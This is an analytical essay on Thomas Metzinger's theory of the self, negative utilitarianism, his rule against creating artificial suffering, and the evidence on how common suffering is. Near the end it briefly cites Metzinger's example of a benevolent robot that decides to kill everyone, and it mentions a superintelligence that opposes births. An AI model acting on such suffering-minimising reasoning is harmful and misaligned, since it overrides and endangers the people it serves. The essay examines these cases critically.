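# Thomas Metzinger on suffering and negative utilitarianism

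## Metzinger's theory of the self and his 2013 rule against creating suffering

Thomas Metzinger (born 1958) is a German philosopher of mind who holds that suffering matters more morally than happiness, and that researchers should not build machines that might suffer. He was professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz until 2019. He set out his theory of consciousness in the monograph *Being No One* (2003) and, for a wider public, in *The Ego Tunnel* (2009). He also co-founded the German Effective Altruism Foundation, part of a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. His ethics of suffering draws on his theory of the self and on negative utilitarianism, a family of moral views.

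### The self-model and transparency

According to Metzinger's theory, there are no selves, but there are organisms whose brains maintain a conscious picture of the whole organism, including its body, feelings and thoughts. He calls this picture the phenomenal self-model (PSM), where "phenomenal" refers to how things consciously appear to someone. In a 2004 lecture, *Being No One*, he described the PSM as what a system must have "to get the conscious experience of being someone".

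Metzinger introduces the idea in *The Ego Tunnel* with a 1998 experiment by Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen. The subject's own hand lies behind a screen, a rubber hand lies in view, and the experimenter strokes both at the same time. After a while (sixty to ninety seconds in Metzinger's own case), the subject feels the strokes in the rubber hand and feels the hand as their own. The brain's model of the body has changed, though the body itself has not, and the feeling of ownership follows the model.

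A conscious state is transparent when the person having it does not experience it as a representation, so its content seems simply real. For example, the brain produces the pain of a toothache, but the person experiences a tooth that hurts, not a signal about a molar, and feels the pain as real and their own. A neurologist with a toothache can doubt in thought that the pain is what it seems, but it will feel no different. Metzinger writes of the self-model, "You do not see it. But you see with it," and claims that most of it is transparent in the same way.

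The theory of the self matters to Metzinger's ethics because he thinks a conscious system suffers when it has to identify with a bad state and can't distance itself from it. Without a self-model, a system's pain would belong to nobody, and a system that could see its pain as a mere representation could step back from it. In the interview *Splendor and misery of self-models* (2018), with Limanowski and Millière, he calls transparency "Mother Nature's most evil trick". His four necessary conditions for suffering are consciousness, a PSM, negative valence (the felt badness of a state that its subject wants to end) and transparency. He returns to them in *Suffering* (2017).

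### Versions of negative utilitarianism

Classical utilitarians add up happiness, subtract suffering, and prefer the outcome with the highest total. Negative utilitarianism (NU) is a family of views that give reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness, though they differ on how much.

Suppose happiness and suffering come in comparable units, which is a large assumption. World A has 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering. World B is empty. World C has 3 units of happiness and no suffering.

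| View | What counts | A or B? | B or C? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical utilitarianism | Happiness minus suffering | A (6 against 0) | C |
| Weighted NU | Happiness minus *w* times suffering, with *w* above 1 | B once *w* exceeds 2.5 | C |
| Lexical NU | Suffering first; happiness only breaks ties | B | C |
| Strong NU | Suffering only | B | No preference |

The figure of 2.5 comes from setting 10 − 4*w* equal to zero. Another version, lexical threshold NU, allows ordinary trade-offs but holds that no amount of happiness makes up for suffering beyond a certain severity. How World A is judged under this version depends on how severe the 4 units of suffering are for whoever experiences them.

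The standard complaint against the stronger versions of negative utilitarianism is that they can rank an empty world above a populated one. R. N. Smart, who coined the view's name in 1958, objected that it would give a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly a duty to do so. Anti-natalism, the view that bringing new sentient beings into existence is wrong or bad, concerns only births and gives nobody a reason to kill.

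### The principle of negative synthetic phenomenology

Metzinger's argument against creating artificial suffering is older than the 2013 rule. Shimon Edelman's *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) traces it to page 622 of *Being No One*. In Edelman's summary, whoever engineers a system to be capable of negative valence has thereby supplied the critical ingredient of suffering. By 2009 the argument had a moral premise. Metzinger wrote in *The Ego Tunnel* that, whatever the theoretical complications, "we can agree not to gratuitously increase the overall amount of suffering", and that people should not even risk creating artificial self-models. The blog series *Let's Read* (2021) quotes the lines just before this, in which Metzinger adapts Albert Camus's idea of a solidarity of all finite beings against death and calls for a solidarity of all sentient beings against suffering.

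In his 2013 book chapter *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, Metzinger defends a rule that he calls the principle of negative synthetic phenomenology (NSP). Synthetic phenomenology is conscious experience in artificial systems, or the research that aims at it. According to NSP, people should neither deliberately create conscious suffering in "artificial or postbiotic agents" nor risk its emergence, "unless we have good reasons to do so". "Postbiotic" covers systems that are neither clearly natural nor clearly artificial, such as human-written software running on living tissue.

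Metzinger illustrates the rule by asking the reader to imagine sitting on an ethics committee. A research group applies for money to breed human infants with cognitive, emotional and perceptual deficits in order to study their psychological development under controlled conditions. The applicants write that the work is urgent and could help cure psychiatric diseases. Any committee would refuse. Metzinger claims that the first conscious machines would be in much the same position as these infants, except that no committee represents them.

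His reason is a prediction that early machines would have bad eyes, bad ears and clumsy limbs, and could suffer as a result of how they were built. A machine almost inevitably needs an internal model of its body to plan its movements, and if that model were stable and conscious, the machine could feel pain as its own. If its self-model were also connected to the mechanisms that keep the hardware running, as human emotion is connected to the brainstem, it would experience a loss of internal control as painful. Such machines would "very likely have many negative emotions", and their makers might fail to recognise them. He also describes a scenario, which he considers extremely implausible on present evidence, where the machines are clever enough to understand that their makers foresaw all this and went ahead anyway.

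The committee case is effective, but it probably supports a broader conclusion than Metzinger needs. A committee would refuse to breed disabled infants for study even if they were sure to be cheerful, because it objects to creating children as research equipment. So readers who reject the proposal are only partly objecting to the suffering. The case also helps clarify his proviso about good reasons, though he never lists what counts as one. The applicants offer urgent science and medical benefit, and he expects everyone to turn them down, so those two reasons aren't enough to justify such suffering.

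The prediction is shakier, since Metzinger presents it as an empirical premise that could turn out false or that people could make false, presumably by building better machines. The step from defects to suffering also needs more than faulty sensors. On his account, a half-blind machine suffers from its blindness only if its self-model represents the blindness as something it wants to end. He expects self-regulating machines to have such wants, which is plausible for hardware modeled on an organism but much less obvious for anything else. He relies on caution to cover this gap. Nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to tell which machines feel, so he would have people err on the side of assuming that they might.

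### The appeal to consensus

The rule rests on a moral premise. Metzinger first puts it "very simply", saying that people should always strive to minimize the overall amount of suffering in the universe and should refrain from anything that could increase it unless they have very good reasons. Read literally, the first half of this premise is strong NU, and the second half is much weaker.

Metzinger presents the first half as an "as-innocent-as-possible criterion", a practical principle that nearly any reader can accept because it matches what they already feel. He says outright that he doesn't want to develop a "metaethical position" such as a refined NU for machines (most philosophers would call that normative ethics). So he appeals to agreement, mostly in rhetorical questions. People differ widely about the best state of the world or of mind, he writes, but they find it much easier to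 agree that a bad state is one that the system in question would prefer not to live through. He suggests that they also share the intuition that nobody should cause unnecessary suffering, believe that nothing can compensate for at least some kinds of suffering, and find that preventing suffering is both more urgent and easier to achieve than creating happiness.

Agreement that needless suffering is bad can't decide between NU and the other views in the table. They disagree only when relieving suffering would reduce happiness, and "unnecessary" suffering is more or less by definition the kind that can be removed without doing so. Suppose someone could remove the 4 units of suffering in World A without reducing happiness. Supporters of every view in the table would approve, including classical utilitarians, whose total would rise from 6 to 10.

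Ease of agreement doesn't support an asymmetry between suffering and happiness either. People may agree faster on which meals are revolting than on which are best, but that doesn't show how much a good meal is worth. Efficiency doesn't require an asymmetry, because a classical utilitarian will also spend money on preventing suffering if it would prevent more suffering than it could create happiness. Urgency is ambiguous in the same way, since on almost any view we should help a person who is on fire before one who is bored.

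A classical utilitarian has to reject the claim that some suffering is beyond compensation, because on the classical view enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. This claim is the only item on Metzinger's list that clearly supports a form of NU, the threshold version, and it is also the most contentious. He gives it a single sentence in this part of the chapter.

None of this requires giving up NSP. A classical utilitarian who believes the prediction about early machines will also want to leave them unbuilt, because their lives would contain more bad than good. The disagreement arises over a machine whose life would resemble World A. A classical utilitarian considers its 10 units of happiness a good reason in themselves to build it. Whether NSP is compatible with classical utilitarianism depends on whether they also count as a good reason under NSP. Metzinger comes closest to an answer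 when he remarks that, if missing happiness is much less bad than uncompensated suffering, it becomes hard to say how much happiness would make such an existence worth having.

### What "moderate" means

In the second part of the chapter, Metzinger calls his premise "moderate negative utilitarianism" and begins with a hypothetical offer. Neurotechnology will give you two hours of the greatest bliss your nervous system can produce, with no side effects, if you first go through one hour of the worst pain, depression and despair it can produce. He says accepting would be rational on "a very simple utilitarian calculus", but leaves the reader to refuse.

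In classical utilitarianism, two hours of bliss outweigh one hour of agony only if the agony is less than twice as intense as the bliss. A classical utilitarian who thinks humans can suffer ten times as intensely as they can enjoy themselves should therefore refuse an offer of both. A refusal may reflect a belief about the human nervous system as easily as a belief that suffering matters more morally than happiness.

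Metzinger draws on Karl Popper for the moral asymmetry between suffering and happiness. Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal for help", but that nothing comparable asks us to make people happier when their lives are already going well. He added that this was not a matter for rational argument. Metzinger adopts the asymmetry as a practical principle for robot ethics and again declines to argue for anything stronger.

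Metzinger distinguishes the moderate view from a radical one whose only principle is to minimize suffering. On the radical view, he writes, people could be obliged to kill every human being likely to have even one experience that he or she would rather not have had. (His text has "quickly and painfully kill", surely a slip for "painlessly".) To avoid this, he says that people must minimize only uncompensatable suffering. Athletes and dieters put themselves through misery for the sake of a later benefit, and parents have their children vaccinated. A sufficiently autonomous robot could also choose to suffer for a later benefit, and he thinks it would be hard to deny it the right. But the compensation has to reach the one who suffers, so human pleasure can't compensate for a machine's pain. Ideally, the sufferer would also accept the compensation in retrospect.

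The other amendment is "untouchable individual rights". A self-conscious being that wants to go on existing and to govern itself has a claim to have that wish respected, and nobody may frustrate it "without good reason". Metzinger doesn't explain how a right can be untouchable and also yield to good reasons. Still, the amendment blocks the killing that Smart objected to, by adding a consideration other than suffering.

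So World A has no fixed ranking on the moderate view. It may be fine if the same beings have both the 10 units and the 4 and would accept the exchange, but not if humans enjoy the 10 while machines suffer the 4. Of the positions in the table, this is closest to threshold NU with rights attached, but Metzinger doesn't specify a threshold or a weight. He lists a theory of compensation among the "desiderata" that a full account would still have to supply.

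His earlier book, *The Ego Tunnel*, was if anything further from strict NU. As *Let's Read* quotes it, he suggests that truth may be at least as valuable as happiness, and that a lonely, ailing scientist's contribution to knowledge can outweigh a lot of unhappiness. According to a summary of the book's last chapter on Deric Bownds's blog, *Metzinger* (2009), he wants a good state of consciousness to meet at least three conditions, including minimizing suffering and having a potential for insight. Yet in the 2018 interview he says without qualification that "we should always try to minimize the overall amount of suffering in the universe", which is stricter than the position he develops at greater length.

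Metzinger discusses anti-natalism in the 2013 chapter as a "challenge of pessimism". Buddhist thinkers, Schopenhauer and, more recently, David Benatar have argued that existence is itself a harm. Metzinger thinks it conceivable that the strong human preference for staying alive is mistaken and rests on an evolutionarily useful self-deception, but he leaves the challenge open. On human births, he claims only that if parents can foresee that their child's frustrated preferences would far outweigh their own frustration at remaining childless, not having the child can be an act of benevolence towards it.

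Metzinger finds it easier to argue against creating self-conscious robots than against having children, because people want such robots much less and so give up less by not creating them. He concludes that synthetic phenomenology "should not be a goal for serious academic research" and supports a moratorium, which he proposed in detail in 2021. This goes further than NSP, which allowed exceptions for good reasons. He writes that people should wait "until we become happier and less self-deceived beings than our ancestors were".

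## The essay "Suffering", 2017: what suffering is and how common it is

The essay *Suffering* (2017) deals with how unhappy people are and how well they hide it from themselves. Metzinger begins by complaining that philosophers of mind have written thousands of pages about colour qualia (the felt qualities of seeing red or blue) and zombies (imaginary beings that behave like people but feel nothing), but almost nothing about boredom, everyday sadness or the suffering that pain causes. He calls this a "cognitive scotoma", after the medical term for a blind spot in the visual field.

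Philosophers discuss pain mostly as a stock example of a sensation. Metzinger follows Sascha Fink, who holds that the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness are as distinct as the hue and saturation of a colour, so a theory of the sensation doesn't explain why pain is awful. Doctors and psychiatrists have plenty of data about suffering, but Metzinger sees no general theory that would cover a toothache, a panic attack and the loss of one's dignity. He wonders whether philosophers avoid the subject to protect their careers or because evolution has made people reluctant to look at it. He includes himself in this criticism, since his own research on out-of-body experiences could help people deny that they will die.

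### Four necessary conditions

Metzinger offers a "working concept" of suffering rather than a full theory. It consists of the four conditions he used in his earlier work.

| Condition | What it requires | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | The system has experiences | It feels nothing, like a person in a coma or under anaesthesia |
| Self-model (PSM) | The system has a conscious picture of itself | Bad states may occur, but nobody feels them as their own |
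| Negative valence | The system is in a state that it wants to end | It has a self but no frustrated wishes |
| Transparency | The system can't experience the state as a representation | It registers the frustration without identifying with it |

Metzinger claims that each of the four conditions is necessary for suffering, but does not claim that together they are sufficient. Because they might be, he would give moral consideration to any system that meets all four. Elsewhere in the essay he requires only a rudimentary PSM, because a system that has one could come to own its suffering.

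The self-model condition is probably the most contestable, because it implies that a creature with a terrible experience but no self-model doesn't suffer. But it excludes fewer creatures than it seems to, since Metzinger requires only a conscious model of the body, not language or beliefs about oneself.

The negative valence condition is also easy to meet, since a system needn't understand what it wants. Metzinger adds two typical features of suffering: a loss of control and a sense that the self is disintegrating. Pain holds a person's attention on the part that hurts, and in insomnia regrets and worries keep coming against the person's will. But he requires neither feature, so a dull meeting counts as suffering if the person in it feels the dullness as their own and wants it to stop. This broad definition makes it much easier to show that suffering is common, but harder to show that all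 of it is morally urgent.

### Counting bad moments

Minimising suffering requires a way to measure it, and Metzinger calls the search for a unit the "metric problem". He assumes that experience comes in single moments, and proposes as the smallest unit of suffering the negative self-model moment (NSM), a moment in which a system feels a bad state as its own. Every episode of suffering is then a series of NSMs, and their frequency is what "we want to minimise".

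Frequency alone is a poor basis for deciding which suffering to prevent. Suppose a moment lasts three seconds. An hour in a boring lecture then contains 1,200 moments, and ten minutes with an untreated burn contain 200. If all of these are NSMs and you can prevent only one of the two episodes, you would have to choose the lecture if you went by frequency alone.

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) concedes that frequency is only "one core aspect" of what people should minimise, and says that a theory will also have to integrate the intensity and felt quality of each moment. He suggests starting with frequency because it is simple, but doesn't say how to combine it with the rest. Combining them would require a scale that compares one person's boredom with the pain of another's burn. Dividing suffering into moments therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of comparison that researchers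 who measure happiness also face.

### The eternal playlist

Metzinger uses a thought experiment to introduce his evidence that suffering is common. Suppose conscious experience continues forever after death, but nothing new ever happens. You relive a list of moments you picked from your earthly life, again and again in random order, and you can't change the list later. Metzinger asks how many moments you would put on it.

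Metzinger and his colleagues in Mainz put this question to a group of advanced philosophy students. For seven days, a server sent each participant ten text messages a day at random times. When the phone vibrated, the participant decided whether to take the moment just before it into the afterlife. Participants chose between 0 and 36 moments over the week. The average was 11.8, which he gives as almost 31% of the moments sampled. In another study, the researchers left out the afterlife and asked participants whether they would like to relive the last moment in this life. They said yes to just over 28% of moments.

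Ten signals a day for seven days make 70 signals, and 11.8 is 17% of 70, not 31%. It is 31% of about 38, so perhaps participants answered about 38 signals on average and the percentage leaves out the rest. The essay doesn't explain the gap, and Metzinger's penultimate draft has the same figures. Missed signals could matter, because people may not reach for their phones when they are miserable or absorbed in something enjoyable. The essay also doesn't give the number of participants. In an interview by the journalist Marlene Halser, *If You Could Relive Your Life, Would You?*, Metzinger recalls that the happiest student chose 18 moments, most of them spent playing music, although the interview also repeats the range of 0 to 36.

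Metzinger acknowledges that the pilot studies can establish little. He puts "data" in quotation marks, calls the studies exploratory, and says that philosophy students aren't a representative sample. He also doubts whether people can pick out a single moment by introspection, and asks whether a pleasant surprise would still be one in the afterlife.

A bigger sample wouldn't fix the playlist question, though. Eternity is equally long however many moments are on the list, so adding a good moment only means reliving the best ones less often. Someone whose whole life was wonderful would still do well to leave most of it out. Metzinger asks in passing whether one could choose only the best moment, but he doesn't conclude that a short playlist is compatible with a very happy life.

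The question about this life avoids the problem, because one extra replay doesn't displace other moments. Yet it got nearly the same answer, which is odd, because students who took both questions literally should have been far pickier about what to repeat forever than about what to repeat once. Metzinger concludes that the afterlife framing adds a small positive bias. It seems more likely that the students answered both questions by judging whether the moment was pleasant, and a difference of under three percentage points between small pilots may well be chance.

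### "Neutral" moments

Even the better question doesn't measure suffering, because most people wouldn't want to relive neutral moments such as putting on their socks. Some of the students made a similar objection, saying that most of their moments were neutral.

Metzinger replies that truly neutral moments are very rare. Most human suffering, on his account, is undramatic, such as slight bodily discomfort, background boredom or vague worry about the future. As he puts it to Halser, "No dramatic suffering, but always a bit bored or slightly annoyed". He thinks it plausible that such states make up most of people's conscious moments, and that people have come to see them as inescapable. On this view, people who call a moment neutral mean that it is their default state. He compares this resignation to learned helplessness, which psychologists first described in animals that had received inescapable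 shocks and later failed to escape shocks even when they could.

No report from a participant seems able to count against this hypothesis, because reports of bad feelings and reports of no particular feeling both confirm it. The hypothesis does have testable consequences, if its defenders accept them in advance. Helplessness involves a belief that one has no control, so people who are given an easy way out of a "neutral" moment should take it. People who learn to introspect more carefully should also reclassify their neutral moments as bad more often than as good. That second result isn't certain, because people also stop noticing comforts. Someone who is warm, fed and free of pain may feel mildly good but call it neutral because they are used to it.

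### Larger studies

In an unpublished study, three psychologists contacted 8,500 people at random times and asked what they were doing. They then asked whether each person would skip to the end of the activity if they could, with the same outcome as if they had done it. Someone making tea, for example, would immediately find themselves drinking it. On average, people chose to skip about 40% of their waking hours. This account is third-hand, from critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022), which takes it from a newsletter that quotes William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

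This question suits Metzinger's purpose better than his own. In 2021 he defined "negative phenomenology" as any experience that its subject would choose not to have, and skipping an experience is roughly that choice. If the 40% figure is right, unwanted experience fills a large part of ordinary life, which is much of what he wants to show. But 40% is well below the roughly 70% of moments that the Mainz students declined to relive. If the two groups were comparable, which is far from certain, people wanted neither to repeat nor to skip about 30% of moments, and those moments seem to have been neutral. The 40% may also be too high as a measure of suffering, since a person on the way to a party might skip a pleasant train journey.

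Researchers who ask people directly about their emotions find more good than bad. Trampe, Quoidbach and Taquet (2015), in *Emotions in Everyday Life*, used a French-language phone app that asked volunteers at random times which of nine positive and nine negative emotions they were feeling. They collected 65,721 reports from 11,572 people:

- only positive emotions, 41% of the time
- only negative emotions, 16%
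- both at once, 33%
- no emotion, about 10%.

Joy was the most common emotion, at 35%, and anxiety was the most common negative one, at 29%. The volunteers had chosen to download a mood app, and three quarters of them were women, so they don't represent the general population.

These figures support Metzinger's claim that neutral moments are rare. How far they contradict his guess that most moments are NSMs depends on how mixed moments are counted. An NSM is a state that its subject wants to end, and a parent who feels love and anxiety while watching a child climb a tree may not want the moment to end. If most mixed moments are like this, the share of NSMs falls towards 16%. If any negative emotion makes a moment an NSM, the share is 49%, and his guess is nearly right.

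Trampe and colleagues left boredom and tiredness off their list, and those are the sort of low-level states Metzinger has in mind. Van der Mee, de Vries and Krabbendam (2026) included both in *Tracking everyday emotional experiences in university students with the distinct mood assessment questionnaire*. They asked 152 students at a Dutch university to describe their mood five times a day for 28 days around an exam, choosing any number of 26 adjectives. The students answered about 73% of the prompts, which gave 16,004 reports. They chose "tired" in 36% of these, "calm" in 20%, "happy" in 18%, "stressed" in 12%, "bored" in 4% and "apathetic" in 3%.

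These students are fairly similar to the Mainz group, and their stress rose and calm fell as the exams approached, which should have favoured Metzinger's view. Even so, they rarely reported boredom. He could answer that people don't notice background boredom, but then the reports can't support his view either. Tiredness is a better candidate for everyday suffering, but whether it qualifies depends on the tired students wanting it to end, which the researchers didn't ask about.

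When people rate their lives as a whole, the average is close to the middle of the scale. According to *Revisiting "Most People Are Happy"*, which draws on the Gallup World Poll, a majority of people worldwide are above neutral in their balance of good and bad feeling, but not in life satisfaction. In extremely bad circumstances, most people are below neutral in feeling too. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) reports the answers to the poll's ladder question, where 0 is the worst possible life for the respondent and 10 the best. Between 2005 and 2011, 31% of people placed themselves below 5, 26% at 5 and 43% above it. The average was 5.3, and in 2023–2025 it was 5.4. The neutral point is uncertain. When the Happier Lives Institute asked 128 people where on a 0–10 scale someone is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, the average answer was also 5.3.

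Contestabile still argues that suffering predominates, but only after giving it extra weight. People below 5 account for about 40% of everyone's total distance from 5. Contestabile multiplies their distances by factors that run from 1.5 at step 4 to 3 at step 0, which raises their share to 58.6%. The factors come from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), whose participants imagined a world containing only extremely happy and extremely unhappy people. On average, they wanted about 76% of the people to be happy before they would call the world good overall. In a pilot study, the same researchers asked how many happy people a button would have to create to justify pressing it if it also created 10 people who suffer. The median answer was 1,000. These answers concern how much suffering counts against happiness, so they can't show that suffering is more common.

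### Narrative self-deception

Metzinger suggests that people's reports might be too cheerful because evolution would favour minds that hide from themselves how many of their moments are bad. An animal that noticed how many were bad might lose the will to act and fail to reproduce. He suggests that whenever the present is boring or unpleasant, the human self-model automatically switches to a longer timescale, on which the person has projects, hopes and a life story with a direction. He calls this "narrative self-deception" and labels it a speculative hypothesis.

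Metzinger's evidence is how the Mainz students reacted to their scores. All of them were surprised, and many began to explain the result away. One pointed to the value of writing a doctoral dissertation. Others said that peak experiences are what make a life good, or that larger stretches of time matter more than snapshots. Metzinger calls these replies "cognitive confabulations". But they are respectable philosophical positions, and some are objections to measuring a life in moments at all. To show that the students were confabulating, he would need evidence that they held these views because their scores were low. He could have checked whether students with high scores said the same things, or asked everyone for their views before the study began.

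There is independent evidence that people misjudge their own past feelings. *Measuring affect dynamics* reviews findings that the last and most intense moments of an experience have too much influence on how people rate it afterwards, and that whatever is on their minds can affect their reports of how they feel in general. These distortions don't necessarily make the past seem better than it was, since the most intense moment may have been the worst one.

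The hypothesis also seems to predict that people will judge their lives more favourably than their feelings, because the deception is supposed to happen in the life story. In the Gallup results in *Revisiting “Most People Are Happy”*, most people were above neutral in feeling but not in life satisfaction. This is only suggestive evidence against the prediction, because the two scales may not share a neutral point.

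People's reports also vary with their circumstances. Matthew Killingsworth, in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), analysed 1,725,994 momentary reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Each doubling of income went with about the same improvement in both their feelings in the moment and their satisfaction with life. If people were deceiving themselves completely, their reports wouldn't show this pattern. They could still all be overrating their experience by a similar amount, which comparisons between people can't rule out.

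By 2021 Metzinger was stating the hypothesis more firmly. He writes that negative feeling in humans is "excessive" and that self-deception largely keeps people from seeing this "phenomenological fact". He also assumes that almost all humans have "Schopenhauerian" self-models, which produce more suffering than joy over a lifetime. The studies above don't establish that, and his pilot studies couldn't have, because they didn't measure how bad the rejected moments were.

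### Existence bias

Metzinger uses existence bias, an idea related to self-deception, to explain why people want to go on living. He calls it the deepest human cognitive bias. In his view, people will do almost anything to prolong their existence, even when this is irrational, because evolution built the drive into their nervous systems. The idea also plays a large part in his thought experiment about a superintelligence that opposes births. Psychologists use the same term for the tendency to treat the fact that something exists as evidence that it is good. In 2021 Metzinger distinguishes his meaning from theirs and acknowledges that people sometimes sacrifice themselves for their children or their tribe. He adds that the craving for existence causes suffering, since humans know that they will die and have to make an effort not to think about it.

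MacAskill holds that life becomes worth living well below the middle of the ladder, perhaps at step 1 or 2, which would mean that nearly everyone has a life worth living. Citing Metzinger, Contestabile replies that people may prefer to exist even when their suffering outweighs their happiness. This is a fair point, and it means that wanting to live doesn't prove that someone is happy.

The wish to keep living doesn't prove that living is against a person's interest either. Calling the wish a bias requires separate evidence of that. The obvious evidence is people's reports of how they feel, which are mixed, with more good than bad in the largest samples. If Metzinger dismisses these reports as self-deception, he has little other evidence that the wish to live is a mistake. Its evolutionary origin isn't enough, because the wish to avoid pain evolved too, and he doesn't regard that as a bias.

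## The essay "Suffering", 2017: why suffering should count for more than happiness

In *Suffering*, Metzinger writes that reducing suffering is much more important than maximising happiness, because frustrated preferences are ethically more relevant than satisfied ones. For reasons of space, he presents this as an "unargued background assumption". He could be wrong about how often people suffer and still be right that an hour of misery matters more than an hour of joy.

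Metzinger had held this view for years without claiming he could prove it. Knutsson (2016), replying to a critic of NU, quotes a passage from *Being No One* where Metzinger calls the view the "principle of negative utilitarianism" and concedes that no conclusive argument for it is possible. In his 2021 paper, Metzinger again assumes the priority of suffering and refers readers to a book by Magnus Vinding for an introduction. The reason he gives is that preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness "in this world", which more or less repeats the assumption.

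As in 2013, Metzinger calls NU a "metaethical position", although it is a theory of what to do. The slip matters mainly because he also holds an actual metaethical view, about whether moral claims can be true, and that view creates a problem for his argument.

### The argument from urgency

His reasons for the asymmetry come later in the essay, in a passage about getting rid of preferences. Put in order, they run roughly as follows:

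1. A person who suffers feels that the state has to end, which Metzinger calls the urgency of change. Suffering also involves a felt loss of control and a sense that the self is losing its coherence.
2. Most happiness involves no comparable demand, because happy people have no strong wish to be happier still.
3. Much of what people call happiness may be relief from the urgency of change.
4. No preference stays satisfied for good, because bodies and circumstances keep changing.
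5. So suffering is a distinct kind of state, not happiness with a minus sign, and frustrated preferences matter more morally than satisfied ones.

Researchers could test the claims about how these states feel. Metzinger expects that if philosophers and cognitive scientists studied suffering seriously, they would "very likely" confirm the asymmetry, and he thinks this would be one reason to choose NU. But they could confirm only a difference in how the states feel, not that suffering should count for more.

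Metzinger claims only that "a lot of" happiness may turn out to be relief from suffering. His case would be strongest if all happiness were relief, because happiness would then be worth only the suffering it removed, and the asymmetry would follow. The pleasure of a cold drink on a hot day is relief, but the pleasure of a good joke isn't, because nobody was longing for the joke.

Impermanence is a weaker argument for the asymmetry between suffering and happiness, because pains such as toothaches end too. It supports the asymmetry only if satisfaction wears off in a way that frustration doesn't. Hunger fits this pattern, because it comes back by itself but goes away only when we eat. Grief is a counterexample, because it often fades by itself.

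### Six ways to minimise suffering

Since suffering needs all four of Metzinger's conditions, removing any one of them would end it. He lists six "logical possibilities" for minimising suffering but recommends none of them.

| Option | What would happen | Condition removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. End existence | Someone kills all sentient beings painlessly and without warning or, in a milder version, only prevents new ones from coming into existence | No single one: nobody is left, or nobody new arrives, to meet any of them |
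| 2. End consciousness | Bodies go on living but feel nothing | Consciousness |
| 3. End the self-model | Experiences continue, but nobody feels them as their own | Self-model |
| 4. End preferences | People remain self-conscious but want nothing | Negative valence |
| 5. Make the self-model opaque | People experience their picture of themselves as a picture, and stop identifying with it | Transparency |
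| 6. Widen identification | People identify with experience as a whole and no longer with a self | Unclear: Metzinger asks whether the self-model condition would still hold |

Some of these options have precedents. Anaesthetists carry out the second for a few hours at a time. Metzinger credits Buddhist philosophers with 25 centuries of work on the third, since they too hold that the self is dispensable. The fourth goes back to the Greek ideal of *ataraxia*, the undisturbed calm that several ancient schools aimed at, and the Buddhist ideal of *upekkha*, or equanimity. Someone who reached this state wouldn't be selective even about their own mental states, a condition Metzinger calls "choiceless awareness".

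With an opaque self-model, a wish could still arise and be frustrated, but this would seem like an event in the organism, not something happening to "me". Metzinger's theory predicts that the sense of being a self would disappear if the whole human self-model became opaque. In 2021 he considers the same design for machines. He cites Agarwal and Edelman, who warn that it would add to the computing load, and he suspects that this extra load explains why evolution has rarely produced such minds. Under the sixth option, too, wishes could be frustrated, but there would be no separate subject for the frustration to belong to.

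Metzinger leaves giving people what they want off the list, calling it "ultimately not a valid option" because of impermanence and the asymmetry. He presumably means that it can't end suffering for good, which is true. But a dentist who repairs a tooth gives the patient what they want and ends some suffering, so anyone who wants less suffering still has a reason to value dentistry.

### The perfect neutral state

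In the same passage, Metzinger writes of a moment with no pleasure and no suffering that "under NU it is a perfect and desirable state". Strong NU counts only suffering, so a happy moment can't be better than a neutral one. The claim doesn't hold for weighted or lexical NU, which give happiness some value.

So Metzinger seems to hold two different views. If reducing suffering is "much more important" than increasing happiness, then happiness has some importance and could improve a neutral moment, whereas calling that moment perfect implies that happiness would add nothing to it.

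One way to reconcile them is to deny that happiness is better than calm. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering and happiness*, describes such a view, Lukas Gloor's "tranquilism", which holds that a conscious state is bad if and only if it contains a craving for change. On this view, a contented person lacks nothing, even if they could be much more excited. Metzinger's urgency of change fits this view well, and Vinding cites it by name. But tranquilism requires that the claim about relief, or a similar one, hold for all happiness.

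Another problem is that strong NU also counts non-existence as a perfect state. According to Contestabile's *Negative Utilitarianism and Buddhist Intuition*, which Metzinger cites, some forms of Buddhism and of NU share this intuition. On strong NU, a planet of serene monks and an empty planet both score zero. All six options are equally good outcomes if nobody suffers along the way, so any preference for the monks has to come from some other value.

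In 2013 Metzinger protected the living by proposing rights for beings who want to go on living. In 2017 his reason for the milder first option is partly strategic. He writes that a negative utilitarian needs the consent and cooperation of the population whose suffering she wants to reduce, so she might respect its existence bias and only prevent new births. This protects the living less well than rights would, because the reason no longer applies once she can do without their cooperation. Metzinger recognizes this danger in his example of a benevolent robot that decides to kill everyone.

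### Wanting happiness to continue

Metzinger may be comparing the wrong pair of wishes. The natural counterpart to a sufferer's wish for the state to end is a happy person's wish for it to continue, which is separate from wanting to be even happier. Brian Tomasik pairs the components of pain and pleasure this way in Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, matching trying to escape with trying to continue, and planning how to stop the pain with planning how to prolong the pleasure. He then imagines a debate in which the defender of symmetry claims that most components can be flipped like this, and the opponent answers that some, such as hormones and physiology, don't flip easily.

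A defender of Metzinger could reply that happy people don't have to want their happiness to continue. Someone in a warm bed may drift off to sleep without minding that the comfort is about to end, whereas nobody suffers without wanting it to stop. The claim about suffering is true by definition, since Metzinger defines negative valence by the wish for an ending. One could just as well define happiness as a state that its subject wants to continue. But then the person drifting off wouldn't be happy, which seems wrong, so the reply has some force.

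The urgency of suffering doesn't show that happiness is worth less. Happiness may lack urgency simply because nothing is wrong. People rarely notice a wish while it is being met, just as they rarely think about air until they run short of it.

### From a feeling to a moral weight

Metzinger argues from the felt urgency of suffering to the claim that it matters more than happiness. To support this step, he points to a widespread moral intuition that helping a suffering person is more urgent than making a happy person even happier.

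In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord considers Popper's version of the same intuition and points out that the people being compared differ in two ways. One is suffering while the other is happy, and the one suffering is also much worse off. To separate these differences, he suggests a choice between sparing an extremely fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would give the happiness, or who hesitates, is moved at least partly by concern for the worse off, and many philosophers who reject NU share that concern.

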